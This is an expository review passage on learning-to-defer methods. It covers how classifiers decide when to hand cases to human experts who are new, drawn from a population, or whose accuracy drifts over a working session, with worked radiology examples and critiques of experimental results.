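The first test simulated ten drivers who slowed down by different amounts in rain and darkness, and a car that could drive itself or hand control to the driver. Fine-tuning on 128 of a driver's trips shortened the average trip by 30 seconds. Knowing the driver's true averages would have saved two and a half minutes, so fine-tuning achieved a fifth of the possible gain.

On CIFAR-10, Raman and Yee simulated experts who were perfect on the first k classes and guessed on the others, and fine-tuned the network on 250 images per expert. Fine-tuning improved the network's predictions of when the expert would be right, especially for small k, but did not consistently improve system accuracy. The network had first learned from CIFAR10H annotators, who are right on about 95% of images. An expert with k = 1 is right on only 19%, so the network's initial predictions for that expert needed a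 large correction.

Raman and Yee also tested 11 real CIFAR10H annotators, with 100 images each for fine-tuning and 100 for testing. Fine-tuning brought no consistent gain. They suggest that real people's strengths are more nuanced and harder to learn. The small samples could also explain the result. An annotator who is right 95% of the time makes about five errors in 100 fine-tuning images, and an accuracy of 95% measured on 100 test images has a standard error of about two percentage points, which is more than the gain from deferral in Mozannar and Sontag's CIFAR10H experiment.

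### Experts as draws from a population

Tailor, Patra and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Defer to a Population*, make a stronger assumption, that the new expert is a random draw from the same population as the experts in the training data. Their rejector takes both the case and a description of the expert on duty. If q_e(x) is the probability that expert e is right on input x, the optimal rule is

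> defer to e exactly when q_e(x) ≥ p(x)

where p(x) is still the probability of the most likely label. The description could be a list of facts, such as years of experience. The general method uses a context set, a small set of recent cases with their true labels and the expert's predictions. A radiologist could produce one by reading some old images before her shift.

The population assumption lets the system infer how well a newcomer will do on kinds of cases she hasn't read. Suppose every radiologist resembles either A or B, and both types are equally common. A newcomer reads four fracture images and gets them all right. The chance of this is 0.95⁴ = 0.81 for A's type and 0.6⁴ = 0.13 for B's, so there is an 86% chance that she is of A's type. Her expected accuracy is then 90% on fractures and 65% on pneumonia, so the system defers only the fracture images to her, although she has read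 no pneumonia images. If she gets any of the four wrong, she is more likely to be of B's type, and the system sends her the pneumonia images instead. Averaged over such newcomers, system accuracy is 84.7%, compared with 80% without adapting and 87.5% if the system knew each newcomer's type.

Tailor and colleagues train a network to make such inferences:

1. For each case in the context set, join the image's features to encodings of the true label and the expert's prediction.
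2. Pass the result through a small network, which outputs 128 numbers.
3. Average these outputs over the whole context set. The average is the expert's embedding, and it doesn't depend on the order of the cases.
4. Give the rejector the embedding together with the features of the current image.

A plain average over the context cases can hide an expert's skill at one kind of case. Another version therefore uses attention, which gives more weight to context cases that resemble the current one. If the current image shows a car, the expert's answers on other cars count most.

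### What consistency means for a population

The training loss is Mozannar and Sontag's loss, added up over the experts who labelled each case:

> Σ_e [ − log s_y(x, ψ_e) − 1{m_e = y} · log s_⊥(x, ψ_e) ]

Here m_e is expert e's prediction and ψ_e is her description. The loss can be computed even if different experts labelled different cases, so missing predictions don't need to be filled in. Expectation-maximisation also handles missing predictions, but it needs a separate network for each known expert.

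For one expert, the earlier derivation puts the minimum at shares of η_i/(1 + q_e) for the labels and q_e/(1 + q_e) for deferral. (The paper's appendix prints 1 − q_e in the denominators, but the shares would then add up to more than 1.) One model can reach this minimum for all experts at once, because its label scores, log η_i, are the same for every expert and only the deferral score, log q_e, changes. The loss is therefore consistent, meaning that its minimiser follows the optimal rule for every expert.

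The proof treats the description as a constant that identifies the expert. A short context set doesn't do this, because different experts can give the same answers. The weight on deferral at the minimum is then the average of q_e(x) over all experts who could have given those answers, weighted by how likely each is. In the example, this average is 0.90 for fractures and 0.65 for pneumonia. It gives the best rule possible with so little information, but only for new experts from the same population as the training experts. Learning what that population is like also takes many experts, because ten experts are only ten samples from it, regardless of how many images each one labels.

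### Results as experts become more varied

Tailor and colleagues first illustrated the problem with simulated data in three clusters. In one cluster, the two labels were equally likely, so the classifier could be right only half the time. Three experts were right 1%, 80% and 95% of the time there, an average of 59%. A system that uses only this average should defer the whole cluster, but its accuracy there falls to 1% when the worst expert makes the decisions. With context sets of 60 cases, the adaptive system deferred nothing to the worst expert and the whole cluster to the best.

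The next experiments used CIFAR-10, German traffic signs and the HAM10000 skin lesions, again with simulated experts. Each expert was always right on one class, or on five of the 43 classes of traffic sign. On the other classes, the expert was right with probability p and otherwise guessed. The context sets had 50 cases, or 140 for skin lesions. Training used ten experts, and testing used five of those and five new ones.

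The experts differed most when p was 0.1. In that setting, the adaptive systems deferred much more accurately than a system trained on the average expert, and their overall accuracy was also higher. The advantage shrank as p rose to 0.95, where the experts were nearly interchangeable. Embeddings also worked better than fine-tuning on the context set, particularly with varied experts. In a timing test on CIFAR-100, a pass over 5,000 images took 15 seconds with embeddings and 248 seconds with fine-tuning, which has to adjust the model again whenever the expert changes.

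The CIFAR-10 test leaves little room for improvement when the experts are most varied, because each expert is perfect on only one class, which makes up a tenth of the images. If the classifier is right on 88% of that class, deferring all of it adds only about 1.2 points to system accuracy. The experiment shows that the rejector can find an expert's speciality, but a radiologist who reads 50 images a day would need about a day to provide the 50 readings, and she might have to repeat them as her skills change.

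The experiment testing attention used CIFAR-100, with the 100 classes merged into 20 groups. Each expert was perfect on 12 of the original classes, but the context set gave only the group labels. Attention did better than the plain average. A context set of 100 images contains about one image per original class, so the system has to judge an expert's skill on a class from a single answer or from answers on similar classes.

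When Tailor and colleagues left the context set (the sample of an expert's predictions) empty on CIFAR-10, the system classified nearly 99% of the images itself instead of deferring. They call this safe, but with no information about an individual expert, the best rule is to go by the population average. If most of a hospital's radiologists are better than its classifier, that means deferring.

### A few demonstrations from each training expert

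In Tailor and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, each new expert supplied 50 predictions, but training used 450,000, from ten simulated experts who each labeled 45,000 images. Ramgolam and colleagues reduce the number of predictions needed for training. They train one model for all experts, which predicts from an expert's embedding and an image whether that expert would be right. FixMatch's pseudo-labels let the model learn from unannotated images too. The model's hard guesses then fill in each expert's missing predictions, and Tailor and colleagues' system trains on the completed set. The system still uses the encoder that produced the embeddings, so a new expert needs only a context set.

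They tested the method on CIFAR-10, traffic signs and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing in ten classes. The number of labels ranged from two to 250 per class for each of ten simulated experts. With 100 labels per expert, or 86 for traffic signs, accuracy in per cent was as follows:

| | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 90.4 | 76.3 | 74.8 |
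| Expert alone | 82.0 | 82.0 | 86.9 |
| System for the average expert | 91.8 | 85.8 | 90.2 |
| Same system, fine-tuned to each expert | 92.5 | 85.8 | 91.6 |
| Embedding | 93.2 | 89.1 | 92.9 |
| Embedding with attention | 93.1 | 88.8 | 92.9 |

Ramgolam and colleagues report that these accuracies are close to what the same systems achieve when trained on every expert's true predictions, and that 50 labels per expert remove most of the difference. On traffic signs, the experts were right on 95.0% of the images that the attention version deferred, the same as with full annotation. They found that the method also worked for the five test experts who had supplied no training labels.

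Much of the gain came from deferring at all, rather than from adapting to the individual expert. On CIFAR-10, the system for the average expert scored 9.5 points above the classifier, and embeddings added 3.3 more. On traffic signs, the gains were 15.4 and 2.7 points.

The simulated experts also made the task easy. Each was always right on eight of the ten classes, or 34 of the 43 signs, and always wrong on the others, so one prediction per class would show exactly which classes an expert knew. With such experts, rounding the guesses to "right" or "wrong" does no harm. The new experts couldn't differ much from the old ones either, because any two experts who each know eight of ten classes have at least six in common.

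The network that supplied the image features for modelling the experts was much larger than the deferral system's classifier. The researchers kept the classifier small because a large one would have been nearly perfect, leaving few cases to defer. A hospital with such a strong network would use it as the classifier too, and so have less to gain from deferring to its experts.

Results were worse with weaker experts. When each expert knew only two CIFAR-10 classes, the system for the average expert was 11.8 points less accurate than the classifier alone. The embedding version was 0.9 points less accurate than the classifier, and the attention version was 3.6 points less accurate. Ramgolam and colleagues also warn that the method needs clean starting labels, in which the expert is consistently right or consistently wrong on each type of image. They did not test the method with real people, whose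 errors are rarely that consistent.

### Newcomers unlike the training experts

The population assumption can reduce accuracy when it is wrong. Suppose the system, which assumes every expert is type A or B, is paired with a radiologist who is right on 60% of both kinds of image. If she gets all four fracture images right, the system classifies her as type A and sends her the fracture images. Otherwise, it classifies her as type B and sends her the pneumonia images. Accuracy is 70% in both cases, compared with 80% if the system never deferred to her. More fracture readings would only increase the system's confidence that she is good at pneumonia.

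*Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts* traces part of the problem to the design of the encoders. They receive information about each class in a fixed position, so a network can learn shortcuts tied to particular classes. For instance, if every radiologist in the training data was good at fractures, the network may learn to defer fractures to any radiologist. It may then defer them to a new radiologist who is bad at them, even though her context set includes her errors.

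One remedy is to estimate each expert's skill directly, without a learned embedding. *Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer* (Strong, Saha and colleagues, 2025) does this with a Bayesian model of the expert's behaviour. A simple profile of this kind starts each class at the population average, 77.5% in the example, and treats that average as four earlier readings, 3.1 of them correct. If the expert then reads four fracture images correctly, the estimate for fractures is (3.1 + 4)/(4 + 4), or 89%. If only three of the four are correct, it is 76%. The estimate for pneumonia stays at 77.5% until the expert reads some pneumonia images.

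With this profile, the system defers fractures only after four correct readings and always classifies pneumonia itself. Its average accuracy for newcomers of types A and B is 82.4%, compared with 84.7% for the system that knows the two types. But for the radiologist who is 60% accurate on everything, its accuracy is 78.7%, compared with 70% for the other system. Because it draws no conclusions about one class from readings of another, the system learns less from each reading but also avoids drawing wrong conclusions across classes.

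Identity-Free Deferral uses such a profile and also removes the class names from the rejector's input. The rejector receives numbers such as the classifier's confidence in its top label and the expert's estimated skill on that label. If these are 0.6 and 0.9, it makes the same decision whether the label is "fracture" or "pneumonia", so what it learned about one class applies to the others. Training needs expert predictions only for the context sets. The method generalised better to unseen experts than earlier methods on medical images and on ImageNet-16H with real annotators, and it used fewer annotations. The real annotators make this better evidence than the tests of embeddings. But a single skill estimate per class can't represent a radiologist who reads fractures well from one scanner and badly from another, a difference that attention could in principle detect.

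*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) proposes a way to defer without training a rejector. It uses conformal prediction, which turns a classifier's output into a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. If the set has several labels, the system picks the expert who is best at telling them apart, based on a small assessment set for each expert. A new expert requires a new assessment but no retraining. On two data sets with several experts, the method matched or beat learned systems in some settings with few annotations, while using up to 91.3% fewer expert labels. But like a reject option, it uses only the classifier's uncertainty to decide whether to defer.

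There is less theory for unseen experts than for known ones. For example, *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) gives guarantees for small model classes, but they cover only known experts, and the paper leaves unseen ones to future work.

### When the same person changes

An expert can also become unfamiliar to the system when her own performance changes. Mou and colleagues found nine CIFAR10H annotators who passed the attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than ten points between the two halves of their session. With about 50 labels on each of 10,000 images and 200 images per session, there must have been roughly 2,500 annotators. If all of them had a constant accuracy of 95%, one or two would show such a fall by chance, and less accurate annotators would add to that number. So some of the nine probably did not really decline.

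The optimal rule for a drifting expert compares the classifier's probability with the expert's probability of being right at that moment. Mou and colleagues tested two ways to learn it. One has a separate deferral output for each position in the session. The other uses a recurrent network, which carries information from one case to the next and also receives the expert's most recent known result, right or wrong. They simulated experts on CIFAR-10 whose accuracy followed the curves of three real annotators over 50 steps. System accuracy, in per cent, was:

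| Method | Annotator 454 | Annotator 1004 | Annotator 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rule for the whole session | 90.38 | 91.51 | 93.93 |
| Separate output for each step | 93.83 | 93.52 | 94.86 |
| Recurrent network | 93.70 | 93.66 | 94.84 |
| Recurrent network, no results from the expert | 93.34 | 93.62 | 94.80 |

Withholding the expert's results reduced the gain by at most 0.36 points, so nearly all of it came from learning the usual course of the session in advance. Learning that course requires many predictions from the same expert at every step, which a hospital doesn't have for a newcomer. The results mattered more when the expert departed from her usual pattern. When annotator 454's accuracy temporarily dropped by a further 15 points, withholding the results reduced the gain by 0.58 points.

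Mou and colleagues also replayed each annotator's 200 real answers in their original order. The recurrent network beat the single rule by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, and the first two gains were statistically significant. The replay shows that the system can cope with real errors, which depend on the image as well as the time. But the accuracy curves used in training came from these same answers, so the replay does not show that an annotator would tire in the same way on another day.

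On CheXpert, the researchers simulated a radiologist who tires over each working day, based on a study of fatigue in trainee radiologists. The recurrent network achieved an area under the ROC curve of 0.836, compared with 0.792 for a single rule for each day. However, the researchers had exaggerated the drift in the simulated radiologist's performance to make the methods easier to tell apart.

Once the system stops deferring to a tired radiologist, it gets no more results from her and can't tell if she has recovered after lunch. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring to her to find out, much as the algorithm in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* sometimes picks an option at random.
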